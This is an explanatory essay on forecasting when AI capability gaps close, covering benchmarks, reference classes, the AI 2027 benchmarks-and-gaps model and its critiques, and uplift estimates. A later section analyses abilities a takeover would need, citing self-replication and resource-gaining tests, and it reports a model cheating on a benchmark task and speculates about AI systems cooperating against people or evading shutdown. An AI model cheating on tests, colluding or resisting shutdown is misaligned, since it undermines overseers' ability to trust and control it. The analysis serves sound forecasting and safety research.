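GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model all the information it needs in one message, then grade the result. An employee would ask questions, hear objections and revise. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change how people work, with more delegating and checking, before they lead to full automation of jobs. Like most benchmarks, both tests also largely omit organisational difficulties.

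A list of paid tasks also misses abilities that everyone takes for granted. No client hires a freelancer just to notice that a project has stopped making sense, although many projects depend on somebody noticing. If AI lacks such an ability, the sample may show only a low score on a long project and not the cause.

Researchers also disagree about which work to sample. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks can't justify the price of a leading model. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the most impact, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. That is sensible for tracking the effects of frontier models, but a forecaster who wants to know how often weaknesses close in general still needs the mundane tasks, because leaving them out brings back selection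 by commercial interest.

### Jaggedness profiles

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a standard way to record all of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Evaluators would choose a set of abilities, score the model on each in human standard deviations, and publish the full profile. A gap would then appear as a low score even if nobody had complained about it.

They suggest three ways to choose the abilities. One is to use ten to twenty broad categories from psychology, such as memory and reasoning, but a good score on these may not predict good performance on practical tasks. Lists of work skills are closer to practice but much longer, with 232 activities in O\*NET and about 14,000 skills in ESCO, its European counterpart. Evaluators could also use records of what people ask AI to do, but these would probably underrepresent AI's weaknesses, because people stop giving AI tasks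 that it does badly.

The profile also yields a single number, the jaggedness index. If z is a model's score on one ability, the calculation first limits extreme values and then takes the standard deviation across all N abilities:

z′ = max(−3, min(3, z)), and J = √(Σ(z′ − mean of z′)² / N)

A model has a J of 0 if it is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on AIME 2025 and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, so its J for those two tests is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tests, which lowered J to 0.91.

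Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two heavily targeted benchmarks can't show whether Gemini's abilities became more even overall. The scores also use different comparison groups. The AIME score is relative to strong mathematics students, while the ARC score is relative to a broader group of people. Compared with ordinary adults on both, the two models would look far more uneven.

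The limit of three standard deviations makes gaps harder to forecast because it can hide progress. A model that improves from eight standard deviations below people to four below would score −3 both times. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing the original scores alongside the limited ones.

### What a random sample of abilities would require

Profiles would be much better evidence about unmeasured gaps if evaluators drew the abilities at random, but they would first need a list to draw from. Making one takes a lot of work even for a single field. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, based on published studies and brainstorming, and its publisher, Epoch AI, asks readers to point out any that are missing. A list of all human abilities would be far longer and would still omit those nobody has described.

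The evaluators would then have to build a test for every ability they drew, however hard it was to test, and give the same test to people. Suppose they draw 100 abilities, cannot test 20 of them, and find that AI does clearly worse than people on 24 of the other 80. Dropping the untested ones would give a gap rate of 30%. But the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, and the abilities they cannot test are probably not typical.

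To measure how fast gaps close, researchers would need to repeat the tests on new models for years and keep closed gaps in the count. They would also have to hide the questions, and ideally the choice of abilities, from developers. Otherwise developers would gradually start to target the sample.

Even a perfect sample of 100 abilities would reveal little about rare weaknesses. If 2% of all abilities were of some critical kind, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing none of them and would usually contain three or fewer. A forecaster who cares mainly about that kind would learn more by listing those abilities separately and sampling from that list.

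## Choosing a reference class for gaps that remain

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequencies or durations a forecaster applies to a new case. Even with a complete record of past gaps, the forecaster would still have to choose which ones to include, and that choice can move a forecast by more than a decade.

### One case, many classes

The 19th-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with invented statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but an Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and the two figures support opposite decisions about whether he should go.

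Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everything belongs to countless classes, one for each of its properties, and frequencies vary between them. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. On his account, the Englishman has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is the true one. That removes a puzzle about what probabilities are, but the doctor still needs a number to act on. Hájek thought that theories that escape the problem, such as those that accept any consistent set of personal beliefs, do so by giving no guidance about what to believe.

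The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. In Venn's example, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them. The cases in a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them. For a remaining AI weakness, a narrow class might be gaps in organisational skills that no developer trains for, and nobody has recorded how long even one of those gaps took to close.

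### What people mean by the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the value of reference classes with his experience on a team writing a school textbook. The team expected to finish in about two years. When he asked a colleague how long similar teams had taken, the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. He called the estimate based on the team's own plans the inside view, and the estimate based on other teams the outside view. The colleague's answer was useful partly because it included the teams that never finished.

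Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that "outside view" had come to mean too many things. People used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for their own biases and distrusting anything that sounded strange. Evidence that comparing a project with similar projects helps doesn't show that these other habits help. He recommended that people drop the phrase and name the specific method they are using.

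His advice is useful in arguments about AI gaps. Two people can both appeal to the outside view, one claiming that AI weaknesses close within a few years and the other that ambitious technologies arrive late. If they name their reference classes instead, they can argue about which class the gap resembles.

### Five candidate classes

The table gives a documented case from each of five classes that a forecaster might use.

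| Class | Documented case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks released since 2023 | GPQA science questions, from near guessing to above specialists | 18 months |
| Weaknesses that experts called fundamental | First ARC puzzles, from 2019 to o3 | 5 years |
| Abilities that developers don't report on | Messier software tasks, catching up with cleaner ones | 7 to 15 months behind |
| Long engineering efforts | Driverless cars, from a 2004 race to a public taxi service | 16½ years |
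| Sampled professional work | Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 15.8% | Still open after 8 months |

The GPQA figure is fairly typical of well-known tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. This reference class is the most recent, so it reflects current methods and spending. But every benchmark in it came with a scoring rule that developers could train against, which many remaining gaps lack.

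Another possible reference class is weaknesses that experts called fundamental. These resemble the remaining gaps because somebody had a reason to expect them to last. But the class is hard to use because people mostly remember the experts who turned out to be wrong and pay less attention to claims that still hold. LeCun's physics question, for example, is famous because GPT-4 answered it within about a year.

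Abilities that no developer reports on are closest to unmeasured gaps, but hardly anyone has dated them. The closest substitute for a duration is the lag between progress on two sets of tasks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives one based on METR's tests, which divide tasks into messier and less messy ones. On tasks that take people under an hour, the best model in February 2025 succeeded at about 60% of the messier ones. Models had passed that level on the less messy ones by November 2023, 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. Ho and colleagues found a lag of under three months between benchmarks that developers reported and those they didn't. Both comparisons use tasks that somebody had already found a way to score, so the lag for an unmeasured ability could be longer.

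Driverless cars are the usual example of slow progress. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best entry got just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. Google began a driverless car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within about five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, then expanded city by city.

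How long the driverless-car gap took to close depends on the standard. Cars crossed a desert a year after the first failed attempt, but didn't carry passengers in one suburb until 16½ years after it. Much of the extra time went on rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Together these situations are common enough to matter, and a mistake can kill someone. A remaining AI gap resembles driving if a system must almost never fail and can't practise safely. The comparison is much weaker for work that a system can attempt thousands of times in software. A reference class also needs more than one case, and choosing driverless cars because they were slow is the same error as choosing olympiad mathematics because it was fast.

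Sampled professional work includes the tedious parts of jobs that benchmark designers tend to skip, which makes it a better reference class for ordinary weaknesses. Few of the gaps it measures have closed so far, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from rising scores.

### One gap in three classes

In Barres and colleagues' human resources task, setting an official start date depends on getting information from other people. Suppose that in December 2026 somebody releases a good test of such work, and the best model passes 10% of it while competent employees pass 90%.

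| Reference class | Case or rate used | Time to reach 90% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent benchmarks | GPQA | 18 months | Mid-2028 |
| Sampled work | Remote Labor Index, 3.0 log-odds a year | 18 months | Mid-2028 |
| Sampled work | O\*NET office tasks, 0.35 log-odds a year | 12½ years | Mid-2039 |
| Long engineering efforts | Driverless cars | 16½ years | Mid-2043 |

A rise from 10% to 90% is a gain of 4.39 in log-odds, and the forecasts in the two middle rows come from dividing that gain by the rates at which the scores rose. The forecasts differ by 15 years, although the forecaster knows the same facts about the gap in each row. Even within one class, professional work, the forecasts from the two samples differ by 11 years. The slower rate mostly reflects how much office tasks vary in difficulty, so the faster one would be the better guide if the new test's cases were all similar.

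Forecasters should average the two classes' probabilities rather than their dates. The midpoint between 2028 and 2043 is about 2036, which isn't especially likely under either class. Suppose the gap has a 90% chance of closing by the end of 2029 if it behaves like a recent benchmark, and a 5% chance if it behaves like driving. A forecaster who finds the two classes equally apt should give it a 47.5% chance. If the best score then rises from 10% to 40% in the first year, the forecaster should put more weight on the benchmark class.

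### How to choose

The most important test is causal similarity, or whether what closed the past gaps is also available for the new one. GPQA had exact answers that a program could mark instantly. In the human resources task, a program could check the final date but not whether the system had handled confidential information properly, and each attempt might take days because other people have to reply. The task is therefore more like Claude's office shop than a science exam. If developers built a realistic simulated office, attempts would take much less time and effort, and the benchmark class would fit better.

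A forecaster should also decide which cases belong to a class before looking at how they turned out. "Benchmarks that appeared in developers' reports in 2023" can be defined this way, but "barriers that AI broke through" can't, because it includes only gaps that closed. Some classes can be repaired by adding the missing cases. For example, a forecaster could collect every claim that experts made before 2023 about what language models would never do, including the forgotten ones, and check whether each held up.

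The reference class must also include cases that are still open, because a list of closures alone makes gaps look shorter-lived than they are. Slow classes need a full range of cases too. Driverless cars look slow next to other finished projects, but a fair class of long engineering efforts would include some that people abandoned and some that finished early.

None of the five classes passes all three tests for the human resources task. Sampled professional work comes closest, because somebody chose the jobs before seeing the results and kept the failures in the count. But those jobs come with complete instructions, and the human resources task is hard because it requires getting information out of people.

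### Lifland's argument from benchmarks and gaps

Instead of choosing one class for a whole problem, a forecaster can split the problem up and look for evidence about each part. The fullest forecast of this kind is the one that the programmer on LessWrong criticised for treating benchmarks as a guide to gaps. It began with an argument that the forecaster Eli Lifland made in December 2024:

1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland's was AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would without any AI newer than 2024. He thought that automating nearly all research engineering would achieve this, if the AI also chose experiments as well as a typical researcher at a leading company.
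2. Choose the benchmark closest to that endpoint. He picked RE-Bench, whose tasks include making a program run faster.
3. Extrapolate its scores to estimate when models will saturate it.
4. List what a system with top scores would still lack. His main gaps were longer tasks, worse feedback, large codebases, and lower cost or higher speed. He also allowed for gaps that nobody had thought of.
5. Estimate how long each gap would take to cross at the 2024 rate of progress, then adjust for changes in computing power and for AI's own help with the research. He found it plausible that AI would reach the endpoint by the end of 2028.
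6. Add the time from there to AGI, which he thought could be about a year.

Lifland called the estimates of crossing times the most important part and the least certain. He admitted that there was too little data to come close to refuting someone who expected the gaps to take a long time to cross.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the list left out the ability to invent new concepts. His example was belief propagation, a method of reasoning with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. It needs so little computation that people could have used it decades earlier, so faster coding would not have led to it sooner. The statistician Radford Neal replied that someone did use it decades earlier. Robert Gallager published the same algorithm in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data, and Neal noticed the connection in 1996. The example supports Byrnes's point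 that good ideas can be delayed for a long time by something other than a lack of computing power. It also suggests that some apparently new ideas are already in the literature, where an AI system that reads everything might find them.

### AI 2027's estimates

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 has a more demanding endpoint called a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers. Each copy would do coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

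Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, about what they thought the best person could achieve in eight hours.

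In the model, the AI then crosses seven gaps in order. It must first complete month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, then do the same in a much larger codebase, then work without tests and from only a vague description. The later steps are handling several connected projects, learning the company's own work, and becoming cheap and fast enough. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months, at the 2024 rate of progress.

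| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model converts these months into calendar time, which is usually shorter because AI speeds up the research along the way. The resulting medians for a superhuman coder were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch roughly agreed with the others about when RE-Bench would saturate, so the disagreement was mostly about the gaps.

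The sums understate the total, because the estimates are very uncertain and the long delays are much longer than the short ones are short. Lifland's 80% range for working without feedback ran from 0.8 to 45 months. For most of the gaps, the model assumes a lognormal distribution, in which

median = √(low × high), mean = median × e^(σ²/2), and σ = ln(high / low) / 2.56

The median for that gap is 6 months, but the mean is about 21. In the model, the gaps are also positively correlated, so if one takes unusually long, the others probably will too. This correlation is a mild version of the common factor, and it makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

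Lifland had better evidence for his estimate on cost and speed, where he could use measured falls in the price of running models, than for his estimate on working without feedback, where he multiplied several guesses. He supposed that losing the chance to pick the best of several scored attempts would set a model back by 1 to 18 months, and that this covered 5% to 50% of the difference between RE-Bench and truly vague work. He then supposed that earlier progress would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap. Jurkovic reasoned that the gap would take 12 to 24 months to close and that earlier progress would have covered about half of that, which leaves 6 to 12 months. Yet Jurkovic's median was 3 months, partly because Jurkovic hoped that training on easily checked tasks would carry over to vaguer ones. Whether it does is one of the main questions about hard-to-score weaknesses, so the estimate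 assumes part of the answer.

### The allowance for unknown gaps

Unknown gaps make up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. This row has the least support of any in the table. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for their figures, and the reasons printed for FutureSearch's figure are copied word for word from those for working without feedback.

The allowance may need to be larger. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task needs, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. It also includes the reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal than RE-Bench is. That is fair, but although a benchmark closer to the goal should leave fewer unknown gaps, those gaps may be no shorter.

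The right reference class would be earlier lists of obstacles to a goal. A forecaster could then measure how long it took to reach each goal after the last listed obstacle was overcome. No one seems to have collected such cases.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. After examining the code as well as the text, titotal found several faults in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

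One criticism was that RE-Bench scores hardly affected the forecast. The text describes fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026, but the simulation instead used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this fit made no sense, because RE-Bench's own reference solutions already scored far higher than the fitted maximum. They were right, but their answer also shows that the past scores couldn't determine the date on their own.

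titotal also objected to the growth curve for task length. In about 40% to 45% of simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings then take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / 0.1 = 10T

The simpler model that accompanied the benchmarks-and-gaps model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months regardless of its starting length. The benchmarks-and-gaps model used the curve for a shorter stretch, where it made less difference.

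Apart from one inconsistency between doubling times, titotal had less to add about the gaps themselves. The main complaint was that the gaps describe a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them. But the assumption that AI would speed up its own development mattered a great deal, since Lifland's median was four years later without it.

To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's time horizons. One never reached a superhuman coder, and the others put it anywhere from less than a year to ten years away. Deciding which past data to extrapolate from, and with what curve, is much like choosing a reference class.

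### Concessions and revisions

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps version from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which added eight months, was to account better for diminishing returns, since each improvement to an algorithm tends to make the next one harder to find.

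titotal's critique led the team to a bug in how the model increased AI's contribution to research. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now and will make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. The model was meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a speed-up of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole number and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median by about nine months.

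*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that all the corrections to the simpler time-horizon model together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also accepted that the model could plausibly do without RE-Bench, which they had chosen before METR published its time horizons.

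The team argued that the exercise was still useful because people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to spend years at law school, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal thought that a complicated model with little evidence behind it mainly gives false confidence. Both can be right about different readers. Building the model made the team state assumptions that critics could then correct, but a reader who saw only the graphs would have had trouble telling which parts came from data.

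In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, published in August 2026 but recorded earlier, Lifland acknowledged that the 10% figure in the original model was a crude choice, made because it seemed roughly reasonable, and that the model far overstated AI's help with research. He thought titotal had made some good points but had been too dismissive of this kind of work. He said forecasts would keep depending on intuition until people agreed on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would count as automating a programmer.

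### The forecast against events

The main prediction can't be checked yet, because most of the forecast dates for a superhuman coder fall after 2026. Results on the intermediate predictions so far suggest that progress has been somewhat slower than the team expected.

The benchmark half was less accurate at first. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, Kokotajlo ranked 41st out of 413 and his colleague Thomas Larsen 16th, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Despite ranking high overall, both did worst on RE-Bench, the benchmark at the start of Lifland's argument. They expected faster progress on it than occurred.

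In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team estimated that by mid-2026 events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it included. It found much slower relative progress in how much AI speeds up software research. That measure comes closest to testing the gap half of the forecast, because an AI system that excels at benchmarks but can't cross the gaps won't speed up research much. The shortfall is partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start.

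Nobody has scored the individual gap estimates. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in 2025 that no benchmark could test them, because AI would already have saturated the relevant ones. Progress in 2026 fits their division between clear and vague work. AI systems can now complete some huge software projects when the specification is precise, but none of the models in Epoch AI's November test met its standard for an employee. FutureSearch expected the vaguer work to take about 18 months, three times Lifland's estimate, and so far the longer estimate looks at least as good.

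Lifland's record also bears on how much to allow for unknown gaps. In 2025 his model's median was December 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030, largely because he expected the model to have mistakes and omissions he couldn't identify. In the 2026 update he judged that 2030 looked more accurate. The model included 5.5 months for unknown gaps, and his overall forecast added at least another year. By his own later judgement the model's allowance was too small, though one forecast can't show how large such an adjustment should usually be.

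The team's forecasts have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a weaker milestone, reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The later update changed the forecast only slightly.

### Measuring all the gaps at once

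In its 2026 update the team no longer lists gaps. Its preferred method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If U is the uplift and U − 1 doubles every d months, then

time remaining = d × log₂((U at the milestone − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift (U) is 2 now and will be 20 when the automated coder arrives, and that U − 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, the automated coder is about 21 months away. Unlike a forecaster working from a list of gaps, one using this method doesn't need a separate allowance for unknown gaps, because any weakness that makes AI less useful to programmers already lowers the uplift, whether or not anyone has named it.

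That holds only while the mix of weaknesses stays the same. A third member of the team suggested in the same update that poor judgement and poor alignment might become the bottleneck for automated coding. Neither was among the gaps named in 2025. If judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could rise quickly at first and then slow down.

Uplift is also hard to measure. METR found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because the people who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months before, and they probably overestimate it. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is between METR's result and the employees' latest estimate. If the true value were 1.04, which he treats as roughly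 a lower bound, the same formula would give 44 months instead of 21.

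## Gaps that matter for an AI takeover

An AI system can be very useful to programmers without being able to take over. Programmers want it to succeed, and they correct its mistakes. In a takeover, people would be trying to stop it, and it would have to keep control afterwards. A forecast of an automated coder leaves out several weaknesses that would matter in a takeover.

Nobody has an agreed list of these weaknesses. The table gives five broad abilities that a takeover would probably need.

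| Ability | Do comparable tests exist? | Does commerce reward progress? | How checkable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous operation | Yes, mostly for software | Strongly | Easy for precise tasks, hard for judgement |
| Planning against opponents | Partly, mostly in cybersecurity | Yes, in security and defence | The winner is clear, but opponents adapt |
| Gaining resources | Partly, in simplified settings | Yes, by lawful means | Easy but slow |
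| Managing people | Hardly, apart from persuasion | Yes | Hard and slow |
| Physical production | Partly, for single robot tasks | Strongly | Easy, but each attempt is costly |

The list covers only what a system can do, not whether it would try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the latter as a matter of how often and why systems use such abilities.

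### The evidence on each ability

Of these capabilities, long autonomous operation has the best tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported further rapid progress on METR's tests, but also that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

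METR added tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A secret project lasting months would need a lot of judgement, so the length of the software tasks a model can finish probably overstates how long it could run such a project.

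Most of the evidence on AI planning against opponents comes from cybersecurity. By May 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Simulations like this test whether a model can carry out a long chain of steps, which is easier than beating people who change their plans. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (*Asterisk*, 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed what a better test might look like. Narayanan suggested using a DARPA contest as a template, in which AI systems attacked and defended against each other. The contest ended in 2016, and he knew of no repeat.

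AISI's RepliBench has 20 tests of the abilities a system would need to gain resources and copy itself across the internet. On 11 of them, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The tests simplify the real tasks, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

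Making money also depends on the competition. Narayanan doubted that running a successful company is a fixed ability, because if an AI system is good at it, rivals can use the same system and the advantage disappears. Cotra agreed that the standard moves, since an AI system starting a business would have to beat people who also use AI. The gap could therefore stay open even while every system improved. But she thought that misaligned AI systems might cooperate against people, in which case people couldn't rely on some systems to keep others in check.

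Hardly any tests measure how well AI can manage people. AISI's persuasion experiments found that larger models changed people's political attitudes more, and that training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. But changing someone's mind in one conversation is only a small part of keeping a group working together for months. AISI's list of public work up to October 2026 includes many studies of cybersecurity, biology, persuasion and oversight, but no title about managing people or physical production. Barres and colleagues found the same gap in ordinary benchmarks.

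The gap in physical production matters most for keeping control. A system that had taken over would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which depend on human workers today. Robots' 12% success rate on household tasks suggests that they are a long way from replacing those workers. Models are much better at telling people what to do. AISI found they were up to 90% better than human experts at helping solve problems in laboratory experiments. The gap is therefore much smaller for a system that has people working for it.

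Companies would pay for some form of all five abilities, so developers have a reason to improve each of them. But companies want systems that manage staff and earn money with their owners' consent, and no customer wants a product that survives attempts to switch it off. Whether commercial progress closes the gaps that matter for a takeover depends on how far the ordinary abilities carry over to situations where opponents are trying to stop the system.

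### Transfer, and why nobody can measure it well

Cotra asked Narayanan how well training on games, code and simulations, which developers can do cheaply, would carry over to surviving in the wild, making money and avoiding shutdown. She knew of no good test. Researchers can measure transfer only if they know that a task is new to the model, and developers don't reveal what they train on.

She thought AI companies were betting on transfer. After ten million rounds of practice on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or an engineer. If transfer works this well, gaps could close in abilities that nobody had trained directly, with little warning from earlier products.

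Narayanan expected most of the learning to happen inside real organisations, which limits its speed. He also stressed the consequences of errors. Booking the wrong flight wastes money, which is worse than the little time wasted by a poor research summary. Evading shutdown is an extreme case, since a system that failed would probably not get another chance.

Cotra and Narayanan agreed on some evidence that would count. Narayanan said he would be convinced if a developer produced a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. He also suggested testing whether a model could learn an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra had found an existing test of this kind unsatisfying because it stopped well short of fluency.

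The ARC-AGI-3 games have since provided a partial test. Models' rapid improvement on them is evidence of fast learning in unfamiliar settings, but losing a game has no consequences and no opponent is trying to stop the model.

Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about how many separate things are missing. Narayanan listed barriers such as reliability, hidden malicious instructions, missing context and cost. Cotra suspected that most of the problems come from lacking one or two abilities, especially noticing one's own errors and learning from little data. If she is right, many gaps could close at about the same time.

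### Waiting for the last gap

The number of separate gaps matters because a takeover that needs several abilities has to wait for the last one. Suppose it needs five gaps to close, each gap takes two years on average, and an open gap is equally likely to close in any month. While all five are open, the next closure takes 2/5 of a year on average. With four open it takes 2/4 of a year, and so on, which gives

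average wait = 2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 4.6 years

The table compares this with other cases.

| Gaps that must close | Average wait for the last | Chance that all close within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five that close together | 2.0 years | 92% |
| Five independent gaps | 4.6 years | 65% |
| Ten independent gaps | 5.9 years | 42% |
| Five independent gaps, one with an average of ten years | 10.9 years | 28% |

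Doubling the number of gaps adds little more than a year to the average time until all of them close, but making one of the five slow adds more than six years. With one slow gap, the average total is about 10.9 years, which is the average wait for the slow gap (10 years) plus the average wait for the last of the other four (4.17), minus the average time until whichever comes first (3.24).

The slow gap closes last about two thirds of the time, so faster progress on the other four has little effect on the average wait. Closing those four twice as quickly would cut the wait only from 10.9 years to 10.3, while closing the slow one twice as quickly would cut it to 6.6.

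An unmeasured gap can therefore dominate the forecast. A forecaster who thinks one of the five gaps is equally likely to average two years or ten should expect to wait 7.7 years for all five to close. More data on the other four would barely change that.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts a similar pattern in the automation of engineering. AI might do nearly everything an engineer does but still lack a long tail of rarely needed skills that are especially hard to train, which would delay full automation until AI acquires them.

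### The whack-a-mole argument

An attendee named Mateusz raised a related objection during a live debate between Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He took it from arguments about AI safety, where a pessimist names a danger, an optimist suggests a fix, and the pessimist names another. Eventually the pessimist asks the optimist to generalise and see that even if every suggested fix works, some danger nobody has thought of will remain, and missing one could be fatal.

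Mateusz thought Demski was in the optimist's position about AI progress. Demski could suggest a remedy for each weakness of language models that Benson-Tilsen named, but Mateusz thought he should expect others that nobody had described. In Mateusz's view, anyone who predicts that superintelligence will arrive soon needs an understanding of intelligence general enough to address all the weaknesses in advance.

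One of Demski's two replies was that the comparison fails because developers can try again. If an experiment doesn't improve a model, they can run another, so they can keep fixing weaknesses one at a time and don't need a general solution. A safety team, by contrast, might lose everything the first time it misses a problem with a superintelligent system.

This is a good answer to the claim that developers must understand everything first. It does little to help predict dates, because the arithmetic above already includes retries. A failed attempt leaves the gap open for another month, and the average wait can still be ten years. Retries also take much longer for some gaps, such as physical production, than for others.

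Demski's other reply was that only the abilities needed to speed up AI research have to improve quickly, because AI could then help to fix the rest. Suppose two of the five gaps block AI research, and each takes two years on average. Both will have closed after an average of three years. At the old pace, the remaining gaps, including the slow one, would take another 7.9 years on average. If AI makes that remaining work k times as fast, then

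average wait = 3 + 7.9/k

With k = 2 the total is about seven years, and with k = 5 it is 4.6 years, the same as if no gap had been slow. So the speed-up can remove most of the delay if it is large and applies to the slow gap. If the slow gap is physical production and AI can't speed it up, the average wait is still 10.6 years, even if AI closes the other two remaining gaps instantly.

### How much does AI speed up the work?

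Benson-Tilsen thought AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. He thought the missing ideas come from long struggle with a problem and that most researchers never have such an idea, so giving them ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many ideas. He also thought the leading companies were mostly not working on those ideas, and put the chance that their work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. He expected that if they kept fixing failures one at a time, their systems would do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative.

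Recent measurements show Anthropic's benchmark progress accelerating by close to a factor of two. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check.

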